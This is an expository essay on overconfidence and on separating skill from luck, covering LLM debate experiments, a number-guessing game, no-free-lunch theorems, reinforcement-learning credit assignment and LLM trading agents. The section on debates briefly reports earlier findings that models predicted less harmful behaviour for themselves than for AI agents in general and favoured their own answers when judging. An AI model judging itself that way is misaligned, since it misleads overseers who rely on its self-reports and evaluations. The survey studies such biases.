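Failing the test proves that people have made an error, but not that they are vain. Moore and Healy describe a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon in which the average participant gave only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. That is far below 50%, so the participants failed the test by underrating themselves. On an unexpectedly easy quiz, people who follow Bayes' rule can fail it by overrating themselves, because they don't realise how easy everyone else found the quiz. Rational people may also go wrong in other ways. Lemoine (2025) shows mathematically that rational agents can, on average, overestimate or underestimate their own ability, depending on how predictable the results of their efforts are.

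### Sixty debates between models

In experiments described earlier, models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, and some favoured their own answers when judging. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked models for the probability that they would win, which neither earlier experiment did.

The researchers held 60 debates among ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six policy questions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Both sides wrote each round's speeches at the same time, so a debater had seen its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not from the current one.

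In 60 debates between language models run by Prasad and Nguyen, the debaters' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the openings, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. These averages are too high, because each debate had one winner and one loser and accurate estimates would therefore average 50%. This conclusion doesn't depend on the verdicts of the language models used as judges, which were unanimous in only 38% of the debates.

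A debater can be right to put its chance of winning at 80% if it is stronger than its opponent or has argued better. Both sides of a debate can even reasonably put their chances above 50% if each knows something the other doesn't, like two poker players who both hold strong hands. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go slightly too far in calling shared high confidence mathematically impossible, although the two estimates can't both be the true probability. Over many debates, though, cases where both sides are hopeful have to be balanced by cases where both are doubtful, and in none of these 60 debates were both sides doubtful.

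Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, under three conditions. The last column of this table adds up the categories in their breakdown of closing bets:

| Opponent | Average after opening | Average after closing | Debates ending with both sides above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 100% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 95% |
| An identical copy, with bets shown to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 93% |
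| An identical copy, with the chance stated as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 62% |

The paper reports that both sides finished above 75% in 61.7% of the 60 debates between different models, and the breakdown confirms this. It gives the same figure for the share of all 240 debates in which both sides finished above 50%, but this leaves out debates in which one side finished between 51% and 75% and the other above 75%. Including them raises the share to 87.5%, so the paper understates this result.

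The models seem to have treated their bets as estimates of their chance of winning, although the rules that Prasad and Nguyen describe didn't encourage this. The winner collected both bets and the loser lost its own, so a debater that only wanted to maximise its expected winnings would have bet everything or nothing, rather than betting 70 because it thought its chance was 70%. But when the models were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their opening bets averaged exactly 50. And in the debates between different models, when a debater's private reasoning contained a number, the bet differed from it only 9% of the time, according to the model that Prasad and Nguyen used to compare them.

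The debaters may also have underrated opponents they had no information about. A model that writes a surprisingly good speech may not account for its opponent probably doing the same, just as people who take an easy quiz underestimate how well others did. This could explain part of the result, since confidence was about nine points lower when the prompt described the opponent as an equally competent copy. It can't easily explain the rest, because a debater that takes this description into account should expect an equally good speech from its copy.

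In a further test, Prasad and Nguyen told models that they were facing a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was again a copy. Opening confidence was 63.9%, almost the same as when the models knew they were facing a copy. The models seem to have focused more on their own speech than on how they compared with their opponent. Some psychologists explain overplacement in people similarly, saying that people give too much weight to what they know about themselves.

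The models differed in how confident they were. In debates against a copy of itself, Gemini 2.0 Flash put its chance of winning at 43% on average at the start and 49% at the end, so it was not overconfident overall in those debates. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was 50%, o3-mini gave exactly 50% at both the start and the end. Human college debaters, in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, put their chances at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more from one debate to another than the models' did.

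As a group, then, these ten models do overplace themselves, because their stated chances of winning should average 50% but are higher. Debate is only one kind of contest, though, and in it skill is hard to measure and the debater's job is to argue that its side is right. A model that has just written three speeches for one side might rate that side's chances highly even if it were only watching the debate. Having a model write a speech for one of two other debaters and then estimate their chances would help to separate its belief in itself from its belief in its case.

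### A lower guess against other machines

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a contest in which every player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone guesses at random, the average is about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero, where nobody can gain by going lower.

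In October 2025 Kim had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a guessing game 50 times under each of three prompts, which described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessed clearly lower against AI than against humans. The typical guess was 20 against humans and zero against both kinds of AI. Kim concludes that these 21 models rank themselves as the most rational, followed by other AI models and then humans.

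This reading is doubtful because a good guess depends on what the opponents will do. Human guesses in this game tend to cluster around 22 to 33, according to Kim, so a guess between about 15 and 22 is likely to win. A model that guesses 20 against people has probably just predicted them well, and it would lose if it guessed zero to prove its own rationality. A low guess against AI models is sensible if they also guess low, as most of the tested models did.

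If anything, some models overestimated how rationally other AI models would play. Twelve of the 28 typically guessed zero against "other AI models", as if all their opponents were perfectly rational. If all 28 had played one another using their average guesses against "other AI models", the average would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8.

The claim that models rank themselves above other AI rests on a much smaller difference. The 21 models' typical guesses were on average 1.15 points lower against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models". Twelve models typically guessed zero in both cases, and the other nine guessed lower against models like themselves. (Kim reports eight in the text, but the full results list nine.) A model could guess lower without believing itself superior. If its opponents reason exactly as it does, it can expect them to lower their guesses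 whenever it lowers its own, which is reason enough to guess closer to zero. Kim also warns that the results may depend on the exact wording of the prompts.

Kim's experiment does show that models expect people and AI to play differently, and that the models act on it. An experimenter could test whether models overplace themselves by asking each one for its chance of beating a randomly chosen person or model, and then having them play. The experimenter could then compare the average estimate with the actual share of wins, as in the debates.

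### Later models

All of these models are now old. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024, Prasad and Nguyen ran their debates between February and May 2025, and Kim used the models available in October 2025. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size or benchmark scores, but they tested only ten models, which is a weak basis for predicting how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would behave. Their main set of debates cost about $13 to run, so repeating it with current models should be affordable.

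In April 2026, the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results, listed *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), which compares people with language models. Its main measure is overprecision. People and models state how likely they think each possible answer is, and they count as too certain if their answers are less spread out than the truth. This would separate excessive certainty from high expectations of success, which a single probability for each task can't do.

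## Success as a fit between learner and environment

A learner can be right about its rank and still conclude too much from it. Suppose coding agents A and B attempt the same bugs with the same tools, independent tests check their patches, and A fixes far more bugs than B. A still may not be the better programmer, because its lead may depend on the kind of bugs they attempted. Machine learning theorists have studied a general version of this problem since the 1990s, and their results limit what any record of wins can prove.

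### Why learning needs assumptions

To generalise, a learner has to go from cases it has seen to cases it hasn't. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use a small puzzle to explain why data alone never determine how to do this. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to work out what it turns 0 into.

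Most people would guess 0, on the assumption that the rule leaves every number unchanged. But another rule also fits all three observations:

$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

Here the results wrap round from 18 to 0, and the rule turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules ($19^{16}$) fit the observations, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. Finding out what happens to 5 or 6 wouldn't help, because the remaining rules would still split evenly among those answers.

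Anyone who prefers the answer 0 relies on an inductive bias, since the data fit the other answers equally well. A learner with no such bias would have to treat every rule that fits the data alike, so it could do no better than pick one of the 19 answers at random. Developers give a program its biases, often unintentionally, when they choose its architecture and training method.

A bias helps when it matches the environment. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models learned English more easily than every "impossible" variant the researchers tried. The researchers attributed this to biases that happen to align with the structure of language. The same biases would have been a handicap in a world where people spoke one of the variants.

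### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this idea into a theorem about supervised learning, in which a learner gets examples with their correct labels and then has to label new ones. It is known as a no-free-lunch theorem, because a learner pays for success on some problems with failure on others. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that:

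- there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the training examples leave some inputs unseen;
- each input has one correct label;
- only unseen inputs count, and the error is the share of them that the learner labels wrongly;
- the learner is a fixed procedure that uses the training examples and nothing else;
- every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely.

Under these assumptions, any two learners $A$ and $B$ have the same expected error, whatever the training data $d$:

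$$E[\text{error on unseen inputs} \mid d, A] = E[\text{error on unseen inputs} \mid d, B]$$

With two labels, both sides equal one half. For any unseen input, half of the labellings that fit the training data give it one label and half give it the other, so whichever label a learner predicts is right in half of them.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) points out that the theorem may fail for other ways of scoring errors. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a related theorem for programs that search for the best solution to a problem, such as the shortest delivery route. It also warns against generalising from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems.

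### Three inputs and four worlds

The smallest useful example has three inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. Two learners, A and B, have seen that the first label is 1. A predicts 1 for the other two inputs, and B predicts 0 for both. There are four possible worlds, each named after the true labels of the second and third inputs.

| World | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 0% |
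| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 01 | 50% | 50% |
| 00 | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all four | 50% | 50% |
| Average over 11 and 10 only | 75% | 25% |

The learners tie over all four worlds, as the theorem requires. If only worlds 11 and 10 occur, equally often, A leads by 50 points. That lead is real and will last as long as the environment stays the same. But A makes the same predictions in every row of the table, so its lead depends on the environment as well as on A.

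If $P(11)$ is the share of the time that world 11 occurs, and likewise for the others, A's accuracy minus B's is

$$P(11) - P(00)$$

The learners tie in worlds 10 and 01, so A does better overall where 11 is more common than 00 and worse where it is less common. Even where only 11 and 10 occur, a learner that predicts 1 for the second input and 0 for the third would match A's score of 75%.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes performance in general as a matter of how well a learner is "aligned" with its environment. For expected accuracy, this comes down to a sum over the possible worlds $f$:

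$$\text{expected accuracy of } A = \sum_f P(f)\, s_A(f)$$

The accuracy $s_A(f)$ that A would have in world $f$ depends only on the learner, and the frequency $P(f)$ depends only on the environment. For A in the environment with 11 and 10, the sum is half of 100% plus half of 50%, or 75%.

Because the formula multiplies the two, the 75% can't be divided into a part due to A and a part due to its environment, just as no part of a rectangle's area is due to its width alone. You can still calculate the effect of changing one of them. Replacing A with B in this environment would reduce the 75% to 25%, and so would moving A to an environment where only 01 and 00 occur, equally often.

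Real neural networks depend on their environment in the same way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on ordinary labelled pictures, and then on the same pictures with random labels. The networks learned both sets of labels almost perfectly, so their training scores did not show how well they would do on new pictures. They did well when the new pictures had ordinary labels but badly when the labels were random, because there was no pattern to find.

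### What a lead proves

The argument against reading superiority into a lead has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A outperformed B on the tasks they both attempted.
2. Whether A or B leads depends on which worlds occur, and how often.
3. Therefore, the lead alone does not show that A is better everywhere.

The first premise is a measurement, and the three-input example illustrates the second. The conclusion follows, but it is modest. A may well keep its lead on similar tasks, and it could even turn out to be better everywhere. Inferring either from its existing lead requires an assumption about future tasks.

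Even a long record of success does not remove the need for that assumption. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms, and supposes that Smith's have usually won. Predicting that Smith's will keep winning means generalising from seen to unseen cases, so the theorem applies. Predicting that Jones's will start winning instead would be better in just as many possible universes, weighted by the size of the win.

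Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a huge population follows a fixed rule that maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and every possible rule is equally common. Each day brings a new number, and only creatures whose rule leaves that number unchanged survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, about one creature in 6,900 is left, and every survivor has a perfect record. Yet only one in 19 of them will survive the fourth day, the same rate as on the first day, so their past success does not make them more likely to succeed on a new number.

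The outcome would be different if simple rules had been more common at the start. The rule "leave every number unchanged" would then make up a larger share of the remaining rules, and more of them would pass the fourth day. How well past success predicts later success therefore depends on which rules were likely at the start.

People assume that the future will resemble the past, and they are usually right to. Statisticians commonly assume that old and new cases come independently from the same source. This is sensible for predicting one software project's bug reports next week from its past reports, but risky for predicting reports from a project in another programming language. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models and treats their false statements as failures of generalisation. On this view, a model may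 succeed on new cases if the patterns it learned from past data still hold.

### Is the average over all worlds a fair one?

Many critics reject the theorem's equal weighting of all possible worlds. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call it misguided. If every raven seen so far was black, they argue, it would be absurd to think the next one is just as likely to be white or red. The world has a great deal of structure, and learners do well by exploiting it.

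Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past examples then never change the odds for a new one. Under that assumption, all learners perform equally well on average. In 1996 Wolpert defended the equal weighting by averaging over all possible weightings, which gives the same result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this averaging still relies on an unsupported assumption, now about the weightings themselves.

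In the 2020 chapter, Wolpert describes the equal weighting as a tool for proving results, not as a claim about the real world, and points out that knowing the real weighting is unequal doesn't tell you which learner to choose. With three inputs, for example, an environment where 00 is common is just as unequal as one where 11 is common, and B wins in the second.

The critics are right that the theorem gives no reason to think all learners are equally good in practice. But the argument about A's lead relies only on the second premise, that the lead depends on which worlds occur, and not on the equal weighting. The critics accept that premise when they credit success to the structure of the world.

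### Do real problems favour simple rules?

A stronger objection is that real problems have so much in common that one learner could be good at nearly all of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Random data almost never have a short program. Of all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. But Goldblum and colleagues found that many real datasets could be compressed a great deal.

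They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even on kinds of data the networks weren't designed for. In one test, they converted tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and gave these to networks built for image recognition. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences, and so did untrained language models with random parameters.

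This is good evidence that the three-input example exaggerates the problem. If most real environments reward the same bias, a learner's lead in one is some evidence that it will lead in others. It also helps explain why one type of network, the transformer, has replaced many specialised programs.

Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute these findings, but they ask what "simple" is relative to and why anyone should expect simplicity to continue. A rule that rounds numbers down to the nearest ten takes only a few symbols to write in most programming languages, yet a learner that looks for smooth curves would do very badly on it. And if the only reason to expect simplicity is that it has worked so far, the argument again relies on past success, which is what needed justifying.

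Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn likewise argue that a preference for simple rules is a substantive assumption, even if the name "Occam's razor" makes it look like a neutral methodological principle. One of several justifications they suggest is that the patterns are simple partly because people made them so, by choosing what to measure, sorting it into categories and combining it in standard form. If so, the people who prepared a model's data deserve some of the credit for its success.

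### Who supplies the assumptions?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin their own reply by pointing out that Wolpert's theorem treats a learner as a procedure that takes in only data, while many standard algorithms also need a set of assumptions as input. A Bayesian learner, for example, needs a starting probability for each possible rule. Empirical risk minimisation, another standard method, needs a list of candidate rules, from which it picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.

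One can justify such a method without knowing whether the list is any good. If old and new examples come independently from the same source, the list isn't too varied and there are enough examples, the method will probably pick a rule nearly as good as the best one on the list. A method that picks the rule with the most errors has no such guarantee. It is therefore reasonable to prefer empirical risk minimisation, even though the best rule on a bad list may still be poor.

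This is an answer to the sceptic who says that no learning method has any justification, but it doesn't show that A's lead makes it generally superior. The same method behaves like learner A if its list contains only "predict 1 every time" and like learner B if its list contains only "predict 0 after the first label", so whoever wrote the list decided which environments the method would suit. Similarly, when a user correctly tells a coding agent that a bug is probably in the login code, part of the agent's success comes from the user's assumption.

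Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker version of the theorem without the equal weighting. In this version, any learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

### Stronger results without an average

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, goes further without weighting the possible worlds. In the simplest case, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predicts each digit before it appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its predictions are right.

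Every learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. Once a learner stops making errors, its own predictions fix the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it can learn is determined by a finite opening. All possible finite openings would fit on a single endless list, but there are too many infinite sequences to fit on one. Belot proves similar results for easier standards of success, such as allowing errors that become vanishingly rare.

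For every learner in this setting, there is another that succeeds on a completely different set of sequences by predicting the opposite digit each time.

Any learner can also be improved on. There is a sequence on which A gets every prediction wrong. A new learner, A-plus, predicts that sequence until a digit doesn't match, then copies A. A-plus can learn everything A can, plus that sequence. But A-plus also gets every prediction wrong on some other sequence, so another learner can improve on it in the same way, and so on without end.

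One learner can be better than another by Belot's standard of success, even without weighting environments, which goes against Wolpert's claim that all learners are equivalent. But no learner can be best overall. These results count possible sequences, most of which have no pattern, so we can infer little from them about how often a learner will fail on the problems people actually give it.

### When a simple rule beats a complex one

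Psychologists reached a similar view of success by studying human decisions. Herbert Simon compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors, because looking at one blade won't explain how scissors cut. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues developed this into the theory of ecological rationality, which holds that a decision rule is rational to the extent that it suits the environment where people use it.

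Much of this research is about heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. For example, a person might choose between two options using only the most telling difference between them. Collins explains in *The power of heuristics* that such rules can outperform complex models because a complex model's extra parameters often fit noise. Gigerenzer claims only that some heuristics do well in some environments, not that they are generally better.

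Suppose a coding agent is estimating its success rate on each of two kinds of bug. A simple rule uses the overall rate from all its past attempts for both kinds. A more complex rule calculates a separate rate for each kind. The typical errors below are the square roots of the expected squared errors, in percentage points.

| True success rates | Attempts at each kind | Typical error, pooled rate | Typical error, separate rates |
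|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 90% and 10% | 10 | 41 | 9 |
| 55% and 45% | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |

With ten attempts at each kind and similar true rates, the simple rule does better because the separate rates mostly reflect luck. It does much worse if the true rates are far apart, and it also does worse once there are enough attempts to measure a small difference. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the simple rule is better, though it might seem irrational to someone who saw only the second.

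Fewer parameters are not always an advantage, either. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn describe how the error of some networks on new data falls as the networks grow, then rises, and then falls again once they are large enough to fit every training example. The largest networks can be the most accurate, although by an older rule of thumb in statistics they should mostly fit noise.

### What "superior" can still mean

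We can still call one learner better than another if we specify where it is better, for example by naming a range of environments. In the range that contains only 11 and 10, A is never worse than B and sometimes better, so A is the better choice however common each environment is. Some ranges are very wide. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) gives the example that always predicting the more common label beats always predicting the rarer one.

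When each learner does better in some environments, anyone who claims that one is superior has to specify how much each environment counts. In the CORE-Bench runs described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the older Opus 4.1 by 36 points with Claude Code but trailed it by 9 with the researchers' own harness. If those gaps are accurate, Opus 4.5 is better on average for someone who does more than a fifth of such work in Claude Code, and Opus 4.1 is better for someone who does less.

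A learner can also be better than others at adapting to changes in its environment. Suppose the labels in the three-input example appear one at a time, and learner C always predicts that the next label will repeat the last one. If 11 and 00 are the only worlds and occur equally often, A and B each score 50%. C averages 75%, because it scores 100% in 11 and 50% in 00, where it makes one mistake and then recovers. C does well in these worlds because it adapts to changes that last. It does badly when labels keep switching back and forth, as in 01, where it gets both labels wrong. Over all four worlds it averages 50%, like A and B.

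Some learners can adapt with a guarantee that holds in every environment. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a forecaster that mixes the predictions of several others, each with a starting weight $w_i$. If a forecaster loses $\log_2(1/p)$ points whenever an event happens to which it gave probability $p$, then

$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of forecaster } i \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

With two forecasters that start with equal weights, the mixture's total loss is at most one point more than the better forecaster's, however long the sequence. This is because the mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the better forecaster gives it. The guarantee is only relative to the forecasters in the mixture, so if they are all bad, the mixture may be bad too.

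Solomonoff induction takes this idea to its limit by mixing all possible computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it is a useful ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can beat a version of it by a wide margin only if that predictor's code already contains information about the data that the ideal learner lacks, such as a copy of the test answers. Real learners have limited computing power, so one can also outperform another by making better use of the same information.

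## Separating skill from luck and favourable conditions

To find out how much a skill contributed to a success, you have to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose a coding agent fixes nine bugs out of nine, and a much weaker agent would have fixed eight of them. The first agent's extra skill accounted for about one fix, and most of its perfect record came from the bugs being easy. You can't in general divide a success rate between a learner and its environment, as the three-input example showed, unless you first choose a baseline, meaning a stand-in that faces the same situation without the skill in question.

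### Splitting one result into three parts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, so it has to work out which of its actions deserve credit for a reward. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, introduce this problem with an example of two people who buy lottery tickets with their favourite numbers. One of them wins a million dollars. Before the draw, the winner's numbers were worth no more than the loser's, so the difference in their results was luck.

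Pan and Schölkopf compare the agent with a reference policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions. They split the return $G$, the total reward from one attempt, like this:

$$G = V_0 + \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} A_t + \sum_{t} \gamma^{t+1} B_t$$

- $V_0$ is the starting value, the average return of the reference policy from the starting situation.
- $A_t$ is the advantage, or skill, at step $t$. It measures how much more the agent's action is worth, on average, than what the reference policy would do in the same situation.
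- $B_t$ is luck at step $t$. It measures how much better the next situation is than the average of those that could have followed the same action.

The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and is 1 in the examples below. Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as a second player called "nature", whose moves decide what follows each of the agent's actions, and they derive the luck term as nature's advantage.

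Suppose a coding agent can repair a bug in two ways, one of which works 92% of the time and the other 88%. The baseline picks between them evenly, so it succeeds 90% of the time. The agent takes the better way and the repair works, which counts as 1:

$$1 = \underbrace{0.90}_{\text{situation}} + \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{choice}} + \underbrace{0.08}_{\text{luck}}$$

An agent that took credit for the whole result would overstate the value of its choice by a factor of 50. If the repair had failed, luck would have contributed −0.92 and the total would have been 0, but the choice would still have been worth 0.02.

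Luck averages out slowly over many attempts. Even if the baseline's success rate were known to be exactly 90%, the agent would need about 740 attempts before its two-point lead was twice the typical chance error in its own success rate.

### The baseline decides what counts as skill

The same successful repair splits differently under other baselines:

| Baseline | Situation | Choice | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
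| Always takes the worse way | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Picks evenly | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The agent's own policy, which always takes the better way | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 |

Reinforcement learning often uses the agent's own policy as the baseline, because the aim is to find actions that beat what the agent usually does. But an agent that has learned to take the better way every time gets no credit for it, since the baseline already includes that skill. Similarly, a chess champion who plays a typical game would score about zero. This baseline can be used to judge whether a move was better than the champion's usual play, but it doesn't measure whether the champion is good at chess.

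Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) give an example with more steps in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. An agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. With random actions as the baseline, all 13 steps earned nearly equal credit, because each had to be right. When the baseline instead headed for the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door earned almost nothing, and the credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

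They also argue that the ordinary advantage can miss some skill. In another example, the agent's first move leads to one of two branches. On one branch, its last move decides whether it gets 1 or 0, and on the other, a coin toss decides. A player who moves at random expects 0.5 on either branch, so the first move has an advantage of zero. Li, Lee and Bareinboim think the first move deserves some credit when it leads to the branch where a good last move can secure the reward. Their method replaces different combinations of the agent's moves with the baseline's, keeps chance events the same where it can, and averages the effects. The first move can then get credit for making a good later move possible.

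### Using what the agent learns afterwards

Sometimes the agent finds out only later how favourable its situation was. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a girl called Alice who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays rather badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal.

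A simple learning method would make everything Alice did in the game more likely in future. An ordinary baseline doesn't solve this. Before the game, Alice didn't know how good Megan was, so she would have assumed an average partner and a 50% chance of winning. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, her play gets credit for the remaining 0.5 from a win.

A hindsight baseline includes what came to light later, written $\phi$, along with what the agent knew at the time, $x$:

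$$\text{credit} = G - V(x, \phi)$$

If a team with a player as strong as Megan wins 95% of the time, Alice's credit falls to 0.05.

The baseline can include later information only if the agent's own actions did not cause it. Megan's general ability qualifies because Alice had no influence on it. The number of goals Megan scored might not qualify, because Alice's passes may have set some of them up. Including those goals would raise the baseline and take away credit that Alice had earned. Similarly, a coding agent's baseline can include the fact that the bug report named the faulty file, but not the existence of a useful test if the agent wrote the test itself.

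Mesnard and colleagues prove that under this condition, hindsight doesn't bias what the agent learns or make the credit it assigns vary more. Alice would eventually learn the right lesson without hindsight, because weak partners would sometimes make her lose games she had played well, but she might need many more games.

### Alpha and beta

In share trading there is an obvious baseline, because anyone can buy a fund that holds the whole market and then do nothing. A standard formula in finance splits a trader's return accordingly:

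$$R_s - R_f = \alpha + \beta (R_m - R_f) + \varepsilon$$

Here $R_s$ is the trader's return, $R_f$ is the return on a safe investment such as short-term government bills, and $R_m$ is the market's return. **Beta** ($\beta$) measures how strongly the trader's return moves with the market. **Alpha** ($\alpha$) is the average return left over after allowing for this exposure, and investors often treat it as a measure of skill. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the remaining variation, which averages zero.

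Suppose bills pay 2% and the market returns 22%. A trader with half their money in a market fund and half in bills earns 12%, with a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of zero. They made a good profit just by being in a rising market. Human traders who credit such profits to their own ability can become overconfident.

More detailed versions also subtract the effect of investment styles, such as favouring fast-growing companies or recent winners. This is another choice of baseline. A trader who bought fast-growing companies expecting them to do well gets no credit for that decision if the formula subtracts the effect of that style.

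### Ninety-one runs in three markets

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six language models trade the shares of 56 large American companies. The three test periods were the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and did not include the strongest models of 2026. After every fifth trading day, each model saw prices and news and chose what to buy and sell at the next morning's opening price.

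A test on past data can easily use information that wasn't available at the time, an error called look-ahead. Wang showed this with a simple rule of buying a share for a day after good news about a company's results or outlook and betting against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so those trades used prices set before the news was published. When trades had to wait for the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

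A model may also remember a period from its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved during 2022. Its guesses correlated at 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. Wang therefore ran most of the tests both with real names and "blind", with names and dates disguised. Real names led the agents to hold more shares, but the agents showed no sign of choosing better ones.

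Memory is hard to rule out in other ways. *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that five trading systems built on GPT-4o performed much worse after the model's training cutoff, and attributed the drop to patterns remembered from training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that comparing performance before and after a cutoff can't separate memory from skill, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff. Four leading models scored better on earlier questions even when every question concerned events after their cutoffs, so memory couldn't explain the difference.

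None of Wang's 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after allowing for exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The largest $t$-statistic (alpha divided by its standard error) was 1.79, below the usual threshold of about 2. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return when gains and losses are both counted as positive amounts. For example, if market exposure earned 7 points and alpha lost 2, exposure's share would be 7 out of 9, or 78%.

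Returns alone would have been a poor guide to skill. In the blind runs for 2022, Claude Haiku 5.5 did best of the six models, gaining 1.4% while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 18.6%. But Haiku 5.5's beta was 0.01, which means it had hardly taken part in the market. In 2026, when the fund gained 12.1%, Haiku 5.5 made only 2.4%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that beat the fund in the blind runs for 2020:

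| Investment in 2020 | Return |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +40.1% |
| A simple trend-following rule | +67.4% |

Sonnet 4.6 looks skilled compared with the first row but unimpressive compared with the third. The 56 companies are large today, so the list leaves out companies that shrank or failed after 2020. Someone who bought all 56 and made no further decisions would have beaten Sonnet 4.6 by nearly 15 points, though nobody in 2020 could have known which companies would be on the list.

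### Random choices and repeated runs

Wang also compared the agents' decisions with random ones by replacing the share in each purchase or sale with a random share from the same sector on the same day, and repeating this 1,000 times. Without skill, the agents' runs would average the 50th percentile of the random versions. They averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance would put four or five in each group.

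Another test is to remove the information that a skill supposedly uses. Wang reran two of the models without headlines, and then with headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change measurably affected their returns, although the agents had originally cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions.

Repeated runs show how much of a result is luck. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed (a number that sets the random elements of a run), ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model could easily put models in the wrong order.

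### Longer tests and stronger models

Earlier studies had reported large profits for trading agents, often in tests on a few shares over a few months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, when holding the shares lost 20%. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem on the same months, it gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

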